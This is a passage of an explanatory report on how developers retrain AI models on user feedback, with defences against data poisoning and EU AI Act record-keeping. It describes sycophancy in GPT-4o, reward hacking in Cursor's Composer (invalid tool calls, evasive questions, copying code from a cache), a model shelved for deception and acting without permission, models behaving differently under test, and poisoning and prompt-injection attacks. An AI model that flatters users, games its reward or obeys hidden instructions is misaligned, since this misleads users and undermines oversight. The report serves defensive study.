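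The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter post on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. A user can press thumbs-up because a response is flattering and only later find out that its advice was bad.

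### Good test results and an uneasy feeling

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. No launch test measured this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems.

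The company then gave the candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were also more likely to come back every day. But the test counted thumbs-ups, which had also helped train the model. As with Kaspersky's poisoned test mail, the result could show that the training had worked, but not that the judgements it relied on were good.

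In the remaining check, experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether it behaved as it should. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But according to the newspaper, three employees said that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this candidate. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. In either case, the people deciding on the launch knew that experts had doubts.

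OpenAI had good measurements but also doubts from its testers, and it released the update because test users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' finding was advisory, so good metrics could override it, whereas a failed safety evaluation could stop a launch.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI announced that it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to:

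- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

The list does not name who may stop a launch.

There is good evidence that OpenAI added the tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main fast version of GPT-5, where lower is better. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so we would expect improvement on a similar test. Early figures from live traffic are stronger evidence of improvement, with sycophantic replies falling by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes further evaluation sets for an October update, including one on emotional reliance.

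Despite new tests, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users and staff noticed the habit, and OpenAI eventually traced it to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal scored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than comparable replies that didn't. The personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The habit also spread to replies without the personality, perhaps because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. A harmful habit could arise and spread in the same way.

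The clearest case of a behaviour finding stopping a launch is from September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. Deception was on the 2025 list of blocking concerns, so the cancellation fits the promise. It doesn't show whether testers' impressions alone would now be enough to stop a launch, because this time the test results matched the researchers' judgment.

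### Reading the feedback before training on it

OpenAI's testers examined a finished model. A developer can also have people read a sample of the feedback while it is still in quarantine. The sample can be random, or a program can choose the items that look riskiest.

A random sample works well for detecting a broad shift like the one in GPT-4o. Suppose reviewers read 500 liked replies from last month and 500 from this month, and judge 100 and 150 of them, respectively, to be flattering. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 27, so a gap of 50 is good evidence that the ratings now reward more flattery. But the reviewers have to be asked about flattery. Checking whether each rating was genuine would have found no problem, because the ratings were genuine. The comparison would also miss the problem if last month's liked replies were already full of flattery.

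Finding a small number of poisoned items is much harder. If a batch of N items contains k poisoned ones, reviewers read n at random, and they recognise a share r of the poison they read, then the chance that they recognise at least one is about

1 − (1 − r × n/N)^k

If 250 of 100,000 items are poisoned, a sample of 500 has a 71% chance of containing at least one. If reviewers recognise one in five of the poisoned items they see, the chance that they catch any falls to 22%.

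### How often people recognise poison

The best measurements of human review come from image data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 professional labellers to check 16 datasets, one for each type of attack. Three people checked each dataset, which held 1,000 small labelled images, 100 of them poisoned. They caught 91.67% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the label, about 89% when the attacker had changed both label and image, and less than 14% when the attacker had changed the image but left the label correct. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images, so on the last kind of attack they did little better than flagging images at random.

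People's ability to spot backdoor triggers in text varies just as widely. In a test for *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), people had to pick the one text with a trigger out of five. They succeeded 97.1% of the time with one clumsy trigger sentence, but only 44.1% after the attackers reworded it to fit the surrounding text. They found a second reworded trigger 23.5% of the time, and did worse than chance when the trigger was a topic instead of a sentence. In the same kind of test on images, reported in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 participants who had been told what triggers typically look like did no better than chance.

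Guessing in a five-way choice succeeds 20% of the time, but this is not evidence that a reviewer would spot one poisoned item in five in ordinary work. The participants knew that exactly one of the five items was bad. A reviewer reading feedback doesn't know whether any are, and most samples of five will contain no poison. The one-in-five detection rate is a guess between the measured extremes for pictures, and nobody has measured the rate for chatbot ratings.

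The last column of the table assumes that reviewers wrongly flag honest feedback as often as Zeng and colleagues' labellers flagged clean images.

| Items read, out of 100,000 | Chance of recognising any poison if reviewers spot 14% | If they spot 20% | If they spot 89% | Honest items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16% | 22% | 67% | 46 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 63% | 99% | 182 |
| 6,000 | 88% | 95% | over 99% | 546 |

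Reading 6,000 items at a minute each takes 100 hours. If the batch grows to a million items and the attacker still needs only 250, reviewers have to read ten times as many items to have the same chance of catching the attack.

### Choosing what people read

A program that ranks items by risk can cut this work. Suppose it picks out 5,000 suspicious items that include half of the 250 poisoned ones. A reviewer who reads 500 of those has a 92% chance of recognising at least one poisoned item, even if they recognise only one in five of those they read. The chance is 22% for a random sample of the same size. The program and the reviewer may also notice different things. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), a survey, found that paraphrased poison can deceive people but is vulnerable to automatic checks. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 documentation that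 human fact-checkers agreed with an automatic grader 75% of the time, and that when they disagreed, the grader had usually found a real error that the person missed.

Some of the sample should still be random, because the program has its own blind spots and an attacker may learn them.

### Two reviewers and planted items

If two reviewers each spot 20% of poison independently, together they will spot 36%. When both read the same 500 items, the chance of recognising any poison rises from 22% to 36%. Giving each reviewer 500 different items does slightly better, at 39%, but having both read the same items shows how often they disagree and makes it harder for one careless or dishonest reviewer to let poison through. A second opinion also helps with false alarms, since 46 flags in a sample of 500 would otherwise hide the one that matters.

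A developer can measure how often reviewers recognize bad items by planting known ones in the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers find 20 out of 100, their true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. With only 20 planted items, finding four would be consistent with a rate of about 6% to 44%. The planted items have to resemble the attacks the developer fears, or the measured rate will be too high. Reviewers may also read less carefully when they expect to find almost nothing, whereas a tenth of the data that Zeng and colleagues' labellers read was poisoned. The developer must remove every planted item before training so that these items don't poison the model.

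Misses matter most when the items that pass review become trusted examples for other checks. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean ones. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3.11%.

### Authority to block

A single confirmed poisoned item should hold up the whole batch. If reviewers read 500 of 100,000 items and find one poisoned rating, the best rough estimate is that the batch contains 200 if they recognise every poisoned rating they read, or 1,000 if they recognise one in five. Deleting the one they found would leave nearly all of them in place. The developer needs to keep the batch in quarantine and look for related items, such as those from the same accounts or on the same subject.

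The review needs someone with the authority to block the update. The reviewer's manager is a poor choice if they have promised a launch date, and so is the engineer who built the batch. The developer should also decide beforehand what counts as a finding, since OpenAI debated how much weight to give the testers' unease when it already had good A/B results. If a senior person can overrule the block, they should have to do so in writing and under their own name.

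If reviewers can block retraining, an attacker could stop it by sending obviously poisoned reports every week, much as a burst of obvious exploits could stop a network detector from learning. The developer could keep retraining on reports from contributors with no link to the attack, provided it can tell which those are.

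## Cursor: retraining on user behaviour every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has released retrained models several times a day. This schedule gives reviewers who can block an update little time to read before it goes out, and leaves no time for a long quarantine. The company has published an account of its process, including two faults that the retraining caused.

### From a keystroke to a new model

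Cursor has described two retraining loops. The older one trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collect the data for the next training step.

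The other loop trains Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's instructions. In 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that Cursor could release a new checkpoint about every five hours. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
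3. Reinforcement learning on these rewards adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The reward comes from how people react as they work, so they don't have to rate answers. An attacker could try to poison Composer by asking for code, keeping the bad answers and complaining about the good ones. Hilel and colleagues used ratings in a similar way to plant a preference for insecure code in a small model.

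According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may train on a user's prompts, code and editor actions only if the user has turned off Privacy Mode. Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams, and a team's administrators can prevent members from turning it off. Much of the training data therefore probably comes from individual accounts, and an attacker can open one more easily than join a company's team.

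It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has since acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two companies trained a newer model together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* does not mention live retraining.

### How a reward changes what Tab shows

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain Tab's reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

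0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model trained to maximise the reward learns to make no suggestion when it predicts a lower chance. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and dismissed far fewer.

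### Why the data has to come from the current model

Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which changes the weights in the direction

average of [ R × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The formula is correct only if the average is over actions that the current model chose, called on-policy data.

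Suppose an old version of Tab showed one kind of bad suggestion 90% of the time, and several updates have cut this to 10%. The old data contains nine times as many rejections of that suggestion as the current model would cause. Training on it without a correction would push against the suggestion nine times too hard. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of overshooting as one reason to keep Composer's data on-policy, or nearly so.

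A developer can correct old data by weighting each example by the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one. This works for a single choice, but the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the current model makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely than the old model did, the ratio is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. One example would count as much as 52 ordinary ones, which makes training very noisy.

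A developer could still combine delayed inclusion with on-policy data by leaving the model unchanged while the data waits, but the model would then be updated less often. The figures in the table are based on everything else in the cycle taking five hours.

| Hold | Time between updates | Updates per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 34 |
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 28 |
| 1 day | 29 hours | 6 |
| 7 days | 7 days 5 hours | 1 |
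| 21 days | 21 days 5 hours | 1 every three weeks |

Holding the data for a week before training would reduce the model's updates from several a day to one a week. Holding it for an hour would reduce the number of updates by only a sixth, but it would catch little bad data, because nobody watches other people's coding sessions the way editors watch Wikipedia.

Cursor expects the loop to slow down as agents work alone for longer. Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour, but these agents may get one only every few hours. The company thinks this rarer feedback will be clearer, since the user will judge a finished piece of work. Slower feedback would leave more time for checks, but each poisoned reaction would probably also affect training more.

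### Which other gates fit into five hours

Cursor's two posts describe neither contributor caps nor tests for poisoning. The company may still have them, since companies often keep such defences secret, as Google did with parts of Gmail's.

A contributor cap fits easily into a cycle of a few hours because it needs only a counter for each account. As with mail reports, the cap has to cover a long period, since three examples per cycle add up to about 100 a week. Each checkpoint also builds on the previous one, so the effect of earlier examples can remain in the weights. Trust weighting fits too, because the developer can calculate each account's score before the cycle begins.

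An automatic anomaly filter can also run in the time available. Comparing each batch with data from the same hours of the previous week would work better than comparing it with the previous batch. The latter would raise false alarms, because a batch collected during the working day in Europe will differ from one collected during the working day in Asia.

Retraining every few hours leaves little time for human review before release. At a minute per item, one person can read 300 items in five hours. If 250 of a million interactions were poisoned, those 300 would have a 7% chance of including any. If the reader recognised one poisoned item in five, the chance of catching any would be about 1.5%. Reviewers can still read the data after the release, but by then a finding can only lead to a correction.

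Holdout replay fits if the developer tests the whole checkpoint, as Cursor does, but not if it tests the effect of each example separately. The test also has to stay out of the training data. Cursor admitted that an old copy of its code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left that score out of the announcement and removed the data for future models. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently from how it does with users. A checkpoint could therefore pass a simulated test and still misbehave after release.

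### A filter that taught the model to fail

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. As a result, Composer never received a negative reward for invalid calls, so it learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

This could happen without the model understanding the filter. If the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time, and success earns 1 and failure −1, an ordinary attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes ordinary attempts at such tasks less likely. The filter removes broken calls before training, so they are never penalized. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, broken calls become more likely as ordinary attempts become less likely.

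Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would now earn −1, less than the model would earn by trying.

This was not an attack, but it matters for any filter meant to stop one. Composer and chat assistants write part of their own training data, so discarding some of their outputs can encourage them to produce more of the same kind. This cannot happen with a spam filter, which does not write the mail it learns from. If a developer discarded every rated reply that repeated the user's words, this might catch some poisoned ratings, but it would also remove the thumbs-down on such replies. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning could then drift towards repeating the user whenever a real answer was likely to get a bad rating. If all rewards were positive, the model would instead learn to avoid whatever the filter removed.

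Counting every discarded item as a failure does not always work, because it would penalize good replies that the filter discards by mistake. Limits based on the contributor's account are safer in this respect, since the model cannot choose who uses it.

### Questions in place of risky edits

The second fault came from the reward. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor does want it to ask when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing falls steeply if this behaviour is left unchecked.

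Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. It does not say how long this took, or why the evaluation suites had not caught the problem. The change from one checkpoint to the next may have been too small for them to detect, like the gradual shifts that can get past a comparison of mail filters. At Cursor's pace, a fall of 0.5% per release in the share of replies with an edit would add up to almost 10% in about four days. Developers should track such a rate over weeks, which is easy to do.

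Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users object to it, so each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. This is partly right, and it probably explains why the company found these faults at all. But users' objections can correct the model only if they affect the reward, and in the first fault the filter discarded the examples that would have conveyed them.

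### The gains in the A/B test

Cursor reports that an A/B test of Composer 1.5 produced these changes:

- Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%.
- Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.
- Latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%.

The company does not report the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. Cursor has enough traffic that even small changes could be statistically reliable, but the first two measures are close to what the training rewards. OpenAI had the same problem when it tested GPT-4o on thumbs-ups.

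Avoiding risky edits could also produce a gain of this kind. Suppose Composer makes 90 safe edits, of which users keep 81, and 10 risky ones, of which they keep 5. Users keep 86% overall. If Composer asks a question in place of each risky edit, users keep 90% of its edits, a relative improvement of 4.7%, but they end up with less finished work. Cursor does not say whether the version in the A/B test had this fault. A count of completed tasks would help show whether it did.

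### Rolling back after release

Without a hold, the developer has to find bad data through its effects on the released model and then undo those effects. Frequent releases make a fault easier to undo if it is found quickly, because going back one day loses only about five updates.

A fault found after two weeks is much harder to undo, because at Cursor's pace the developer would have produced about 67 checkpoints by then. It has to find the first bad one and return to the version before it. It cannot simply repeat the later training without the poisoned examples, because that data came from the abandoned checkpoints and is no longer on-policy. The developer either gives up two weeks of learning or keeps the current model and tries to remove the fault with further training. In both of its published cases, Cursor changed how it calculated the reward or handled the data, and it does not describe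 a rollback.

A rollback also doesn't help people who have already used the faulty model. If Composer had learned to skip a security check, the insecure code it wrote would still be in their projects. A hold would have protected them if someone had discovered the poisoned data in time.

Monitoring has to include what the model does as well as how often it does it. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor used agent-based monitoring tools to find cases of cheating. In one case, the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted feature but instead recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file, which a count of completed tasks would have recorded as a success.

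### Other agents that learn while in use

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop that anyone can run, built for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. A judge model reads the user's next message, or the result of a tool call, and scores the assistant's previous action. The system trains after every 16 samples. In tests where language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, the system took about ten sessions to adapt to each user's preferences.

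Several people can share one of these models, and a user who supplied eight of the 16 samples in a training step would control half of it. Cursor's much larger batches make it harder for one user to dominate a step. Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that hostile feedback could poison the updates and call for stronger filtering, but they did not test an attack.

Published attacks on agents that learn after release mostly target the agent's stored memories or written reflections, according to *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026). The paper's attack uses ordinary requests to plant a backdoor in the written procedures that an agent saves for later. Poisoning of weights that change every few hours seems to have been studied much less.

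The closest measurements are in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that honest feedback can weaken an agent's security. Simulated users asked an OpenClaw agent to read a file or message and carry out the task described in it, and praised it when it did. After 64 updates with OpenClaw-RL, the researchers gave the agent new files and messages in which an outsider had hidden an instruction. This time the user asked only for a report or summary.

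The average rate at which agents obeyed the outsider rose from 7.2% to 46.5% for one model, from 1.2% to 18.5% for another, and from 3.0% to 6.0% for a third. The effect appeared in 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the experiments used simulated services and a short series of conversations. The rate could also rise suddenly. On one task, it went from 27.5% after 24 updates to 75% after 32. At Cursor's pace, eight updates take less than two days, so a security test would have to run on every checkpoint, although Cursor's updates may differ greatly in size from those in the experiments.

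Marking the outside text as untrusted cut the rate on one task from 95% to 37.5%, but the rate had been 0% before the agent learned anything. Better feedback helped more in a version of the experiment where the agent saved written lessons and its weights stayed fixed. In that version, the praise raised the rate from 0% to 35.8%, and adding ordinary reading requests with no hidden task barely changed it (35.0%). When the added files did contain a hidden task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone, the rate fell to 5.8%.

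## The EU AI Act and security guidance: what the change record of a retraining batch should hold

A developer who discovers a fault weeks after a release needs to know what went into every version of the model since then. That information belongs in a change record, which documents what changed in a system, why, on what evidence, who approved it and how to undo it. In a system that retrains on field data, every batch is a change. The European Union's AI Act will soon require some developers to document much of this, but most others have only advice to follow.

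### Who has to comply, and from when

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, or if it serves a listed purpose in one of eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

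Spam filters, chat assistants and code editors are not on the list, so most of the systems described so far can retrain without these duties. But a system's use matters more than its technology. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper whose series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system by building a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general chat assistant.

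The duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

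### What the Act asks of a system that keeps learning

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these loops as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the distribution of the data it receives. For example, recruiters seldom read to the bottom of a ranked list, so a tool that ranks some applicants low will get few decisions about them to learn from.

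Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, including data poisoning. It does not specify which gates to use or how much poisoned data they should stop. Since the 2026 amendment, a system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

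The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they are in use. The logs must help identify situations that could make the system risky or amount to a substantial modification, a term explained below. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, the Act does not specify which data to log, so providers must decide this based on their own risk assessment.

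The European Commission's text of *Article 17* requires providers to have a documented quality management system. It must include procedures for managing modifications, a schedule of tests, record-keeping, and a framework setting out who is responsible for what. It must also cover how the provider collects, labels, stores and filters data, but only for work done "before and for the purpose of" putting the system on the market. Relying on that wording to exclude field data collected later would be risky, because Article 15's duty on poisoning and the duty to manage modifications both continue after release.

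The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical documentation. They include where the training data came from, how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it, how the current version of the system relates to earlier ones, and what relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

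### Changes planned in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For most listed purposes, including employment, the provider does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems and many products need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose it was assessed for. New assessments can be slow. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*, from Spain's AI supervision agency, says that medical device approvals in Spain have taken 6 to 12 months on average, and lately up to 18. If a weekly retraining needed such an approval, 26 to 78 more batches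 would arrive before a decision on the first.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. Annex IV requires that description to include the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Stating that the model will be updated weekly would not be enough, because the provider also has to describe the checks each update must pass.

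It is less clear whether the exception covers a model that the provider retrains in batches. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128* describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and a system whose updates wait for a person's approval does not clearly fit that description. Still, it would be odd for a provider to lose the exception by adding a human reviewer. The question may not matter in practice, because a change that the first assessment planned for falls outside the definition of a substantial modification. But CERRE treats routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind as a grey area, and in June 2026 it was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on the subject.

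The Act's recitals treat a "significant change" in an existing system as much the same thing as a substantial modification. But an older system, such as a tool that went on sale in November 2027, never had a first assessment, so its provider has no plan to compare retrainings with. The provider would be wise to write a plan anyway.

### Advice that goes further than the law

Security agencies and standards bodies say more than the Act about individual pieces of data, but following their guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it. In May 2025, the US agencies CISA and NSA, with partners in other countries, published *AI Data Security*. It advises developers to track where data came from, keep cryptographic hashes that would reveal later changes, and digitally sign trusted revisions.

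*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks and defences. It sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants and controls, so it is more useful for choosing gates than for writing records. In its baseline security requirements for AI, the European standards body ETSI asks developers to document the sources of training data, including feedback from operation, and to test a major update as if it were a new model.

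The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it documents the origin of its data. Companies can be certified against it, and AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* lists it as a relevant reference, but certification does not prove compliance with the Act. A draft European standard, prEN 18286, is meant to help companies show that they comply with Article 17. Once it is adopted and cited in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*.

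AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* similarly recommends recording who changed the training data, what they changed and when. It also recommends comparing each new model with earlier versions and keeping old versions of the data and models for a rollback. The page promotes Amazon's tools for doing this, but the advice applies without them.

The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a medical device together with a plan for its later changes, and UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle makers to manage and document software updates.

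### A record for one batch

A hypothetical company sells a tool that ranks applications for entry-level retail jobs. Recruiters mark each application "interview" or "reject", and the company retrains the tool every week on those decisions. An applicant could cheat by opening a few employer accounts, marking every application that contains a certain phrase "interview", and then using that phrase in a real application.

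The record for one week's batch might look like this:

| Entry | Batch 2028-10 |
|---|---|
| Change | Weekly retraining of version 4.30 to produce version 4.31 |
| Reason | Scheduled update under change plan 3 |
| Collection window | 6 to 12 March 2028, by time of arrival at the server |
| Received | 48,200 decisions from 3,100 accounts at 410 employers |
| Contributor cap | 40 decisions per account per week, which removed 6,150 and left 42,050 |
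| Filter for labels that contradict a trusted model | Rejected 1,310 |
| Filter for near-identical applications | Rejected 420, leaving 40,320 |
| Gate settings | Version 12, unchanged since 1 February |
| Quarantine | Entered 13 March, released 27 March |
| Check on release | Removed 210 decisions from 12 accounts closed since 13 March, leaving 40,110 |
| Human review | Read 500 at random, found no poison, corrected 9 honest mistakes |
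| Test of the reviewers | Found 31 of 50 planted bad items; all 50 deleted afterwards |
| Sample of rejected items | Read 100, judged 93 genuine |
| Hash | One for the released file and one for each decision in it |
| Approver | Release manager, who does not report to the data team, 30 March |
| Rollback target | Version 4.30; trial restoration succeeded on 29 March |

The tests on the candidate model have their own part of the record:

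| Test | Limit set on 1 February | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on holdout applications judged by trained assessors | At least 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Golden set of 1,200 applications | All correct | All correct |
| Difference in accuracy between men and women | At most 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Rankings changed since version 4.30, in a shadow run | At most 3% | 2.1% |
| Rankings changed since the version of six months earlier | At most 8% | 5.6% |

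The company set the limits five weeks before the data arrived. If it had waited for the results, someone trying to meet a launch date could have argued that 87.6% was good enough.

Several entries in the change record are needed to interpret others. "Found no poison" means little without the share of planted items that the reviewers recognised. They recognised 62%, so a sample of 500 would have revealed at least one poisoned decision about 85% of the time if the batch had contained 250 of them, and 54% of the time if it had contained 100. Similarly, the number of rejections doesn't show how much genuine data the filters removed. The sample suggests that about 1,600 of the 1,730 rejected decisions were genuine, a clean-data loss of 3.8%.

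A hash proves that the file in storage is the one the manager approved, but not that its contents are clean. Hashing each decision separately is extra work, but it helps when an applicant asks the company to delete their data. Deleting one application changes the hash of the whole file. With separate hashes, the company can still show that nothing else changed.

Much of this goes beyond the law. The Act requires the data's origin, the cleaning methods, the version history and signed test reports, but it does not require by name a count per contributor, a quarantine date or a file hash. Those entries come from the security guidance or from the attacks described earlier. A notified body can demand full access to the training data when it needs to, so a company that deals with one would find those entries useful too.

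### When a retraining needs fresh approval

Suppose the company described its change plan in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The plan allows weekly retraining on recruiters' decisions about entry-level retail jobs, using gate settings 12, as long as the new model stays within the five limits. The table applies the plan to some possible changes. Its verdicts are interpretations of the definition, and there is no official guidance yet for several of them.

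| Change | Within the plan? |
|---|---|
| The usual batch passes every test | Yes |
| The gap between men and women is 2.6 points | No. The company must not release the model under the plan |
| Recruiters start using the tool for all jobs, not just retail | Unclear. The purpose is similar but more kinds of people are affected |
| An employer adds attendance records and uses the tool for promotions | No. Both the data and the purpose are new |
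| The company replaces the language model underneath | No, unless the plan provided for it |
| The company raises the cap from 40 to 100 | No, because the plan names the gate settings |

A company does not need a new conformity assessment just because a candidate model fails a limit. It can discard the model, find out what went wrong and train again. If it wants to release the model anyway, it needs new approval, and that decision should include an explanation of whether the change affects compliance.

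The rows on other jobs, promotions and the replaced model adapt CERRE's examples. In those examples, the employer reconfigures the tool, which can make the employer its legal provider, with all of a provider's duties.

CERRE also describes a case in which a plan works as intended and harm still follows. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards, with alarms set according to the first system's score. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, within its approved plan, and its predictions for elderly patients improve. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system's alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed that system. A change record should therefore list the other systems that use the model's output and who told their owners about the change.

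A backdoor tied to one phrase could also pass all five tests. If the company found it later, it would struggle to argue that it had determined this change in advance.

### Changing a gate

The batch record lists the gate settings only as "version 12". A change to those settings needs its own record, because it affects every later batch and would be very hard to notice in any one of them.

If the filter that compares labels with a trusted model rejects too many honest decisions, an engineer may propose loosening it. The next batch record would then show fewer rejections, and a reader might conclude that the data had become cleaner. An insider working with an attacker could propose the same change for the same stated reason.

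The change record should give the old and new thresholds, the person who proposed the change, a different person who approved it, the first batch affected, and the results of a trial. For the trial, the company can rerun the last eight batches through the loosened filter and count the extra decisions it admits. It should also run a set of known poisoned decisions through both versions. If the catch rate falls from 71% to 52%, an attacker who sends 600 poisoned decisions gets 288 of them into training instead of 174. That would exceed the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, although the number may be different for a ranking tool.

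The same applies to the list of golden examples, the trust scores, the review sample and the limits for the tests.

These changes may have legal consequences too. CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidance should list changes to safeguards, such as reconfigured filters or new safety thresholds, among those that may alter a system's risk. Where a notified body has approved a provider's quality management system, AESIA's guide says the provider must tell that body about any intended change to the system, and the body decides whether to reassess. If a provider expects to adjust a filter often, it could avoid this by writing a permitted range into the plan, such as a threshold between 0.25 and 0.35, with evidence that the filter works throughout that range.

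### Skipping a gate in an emergency

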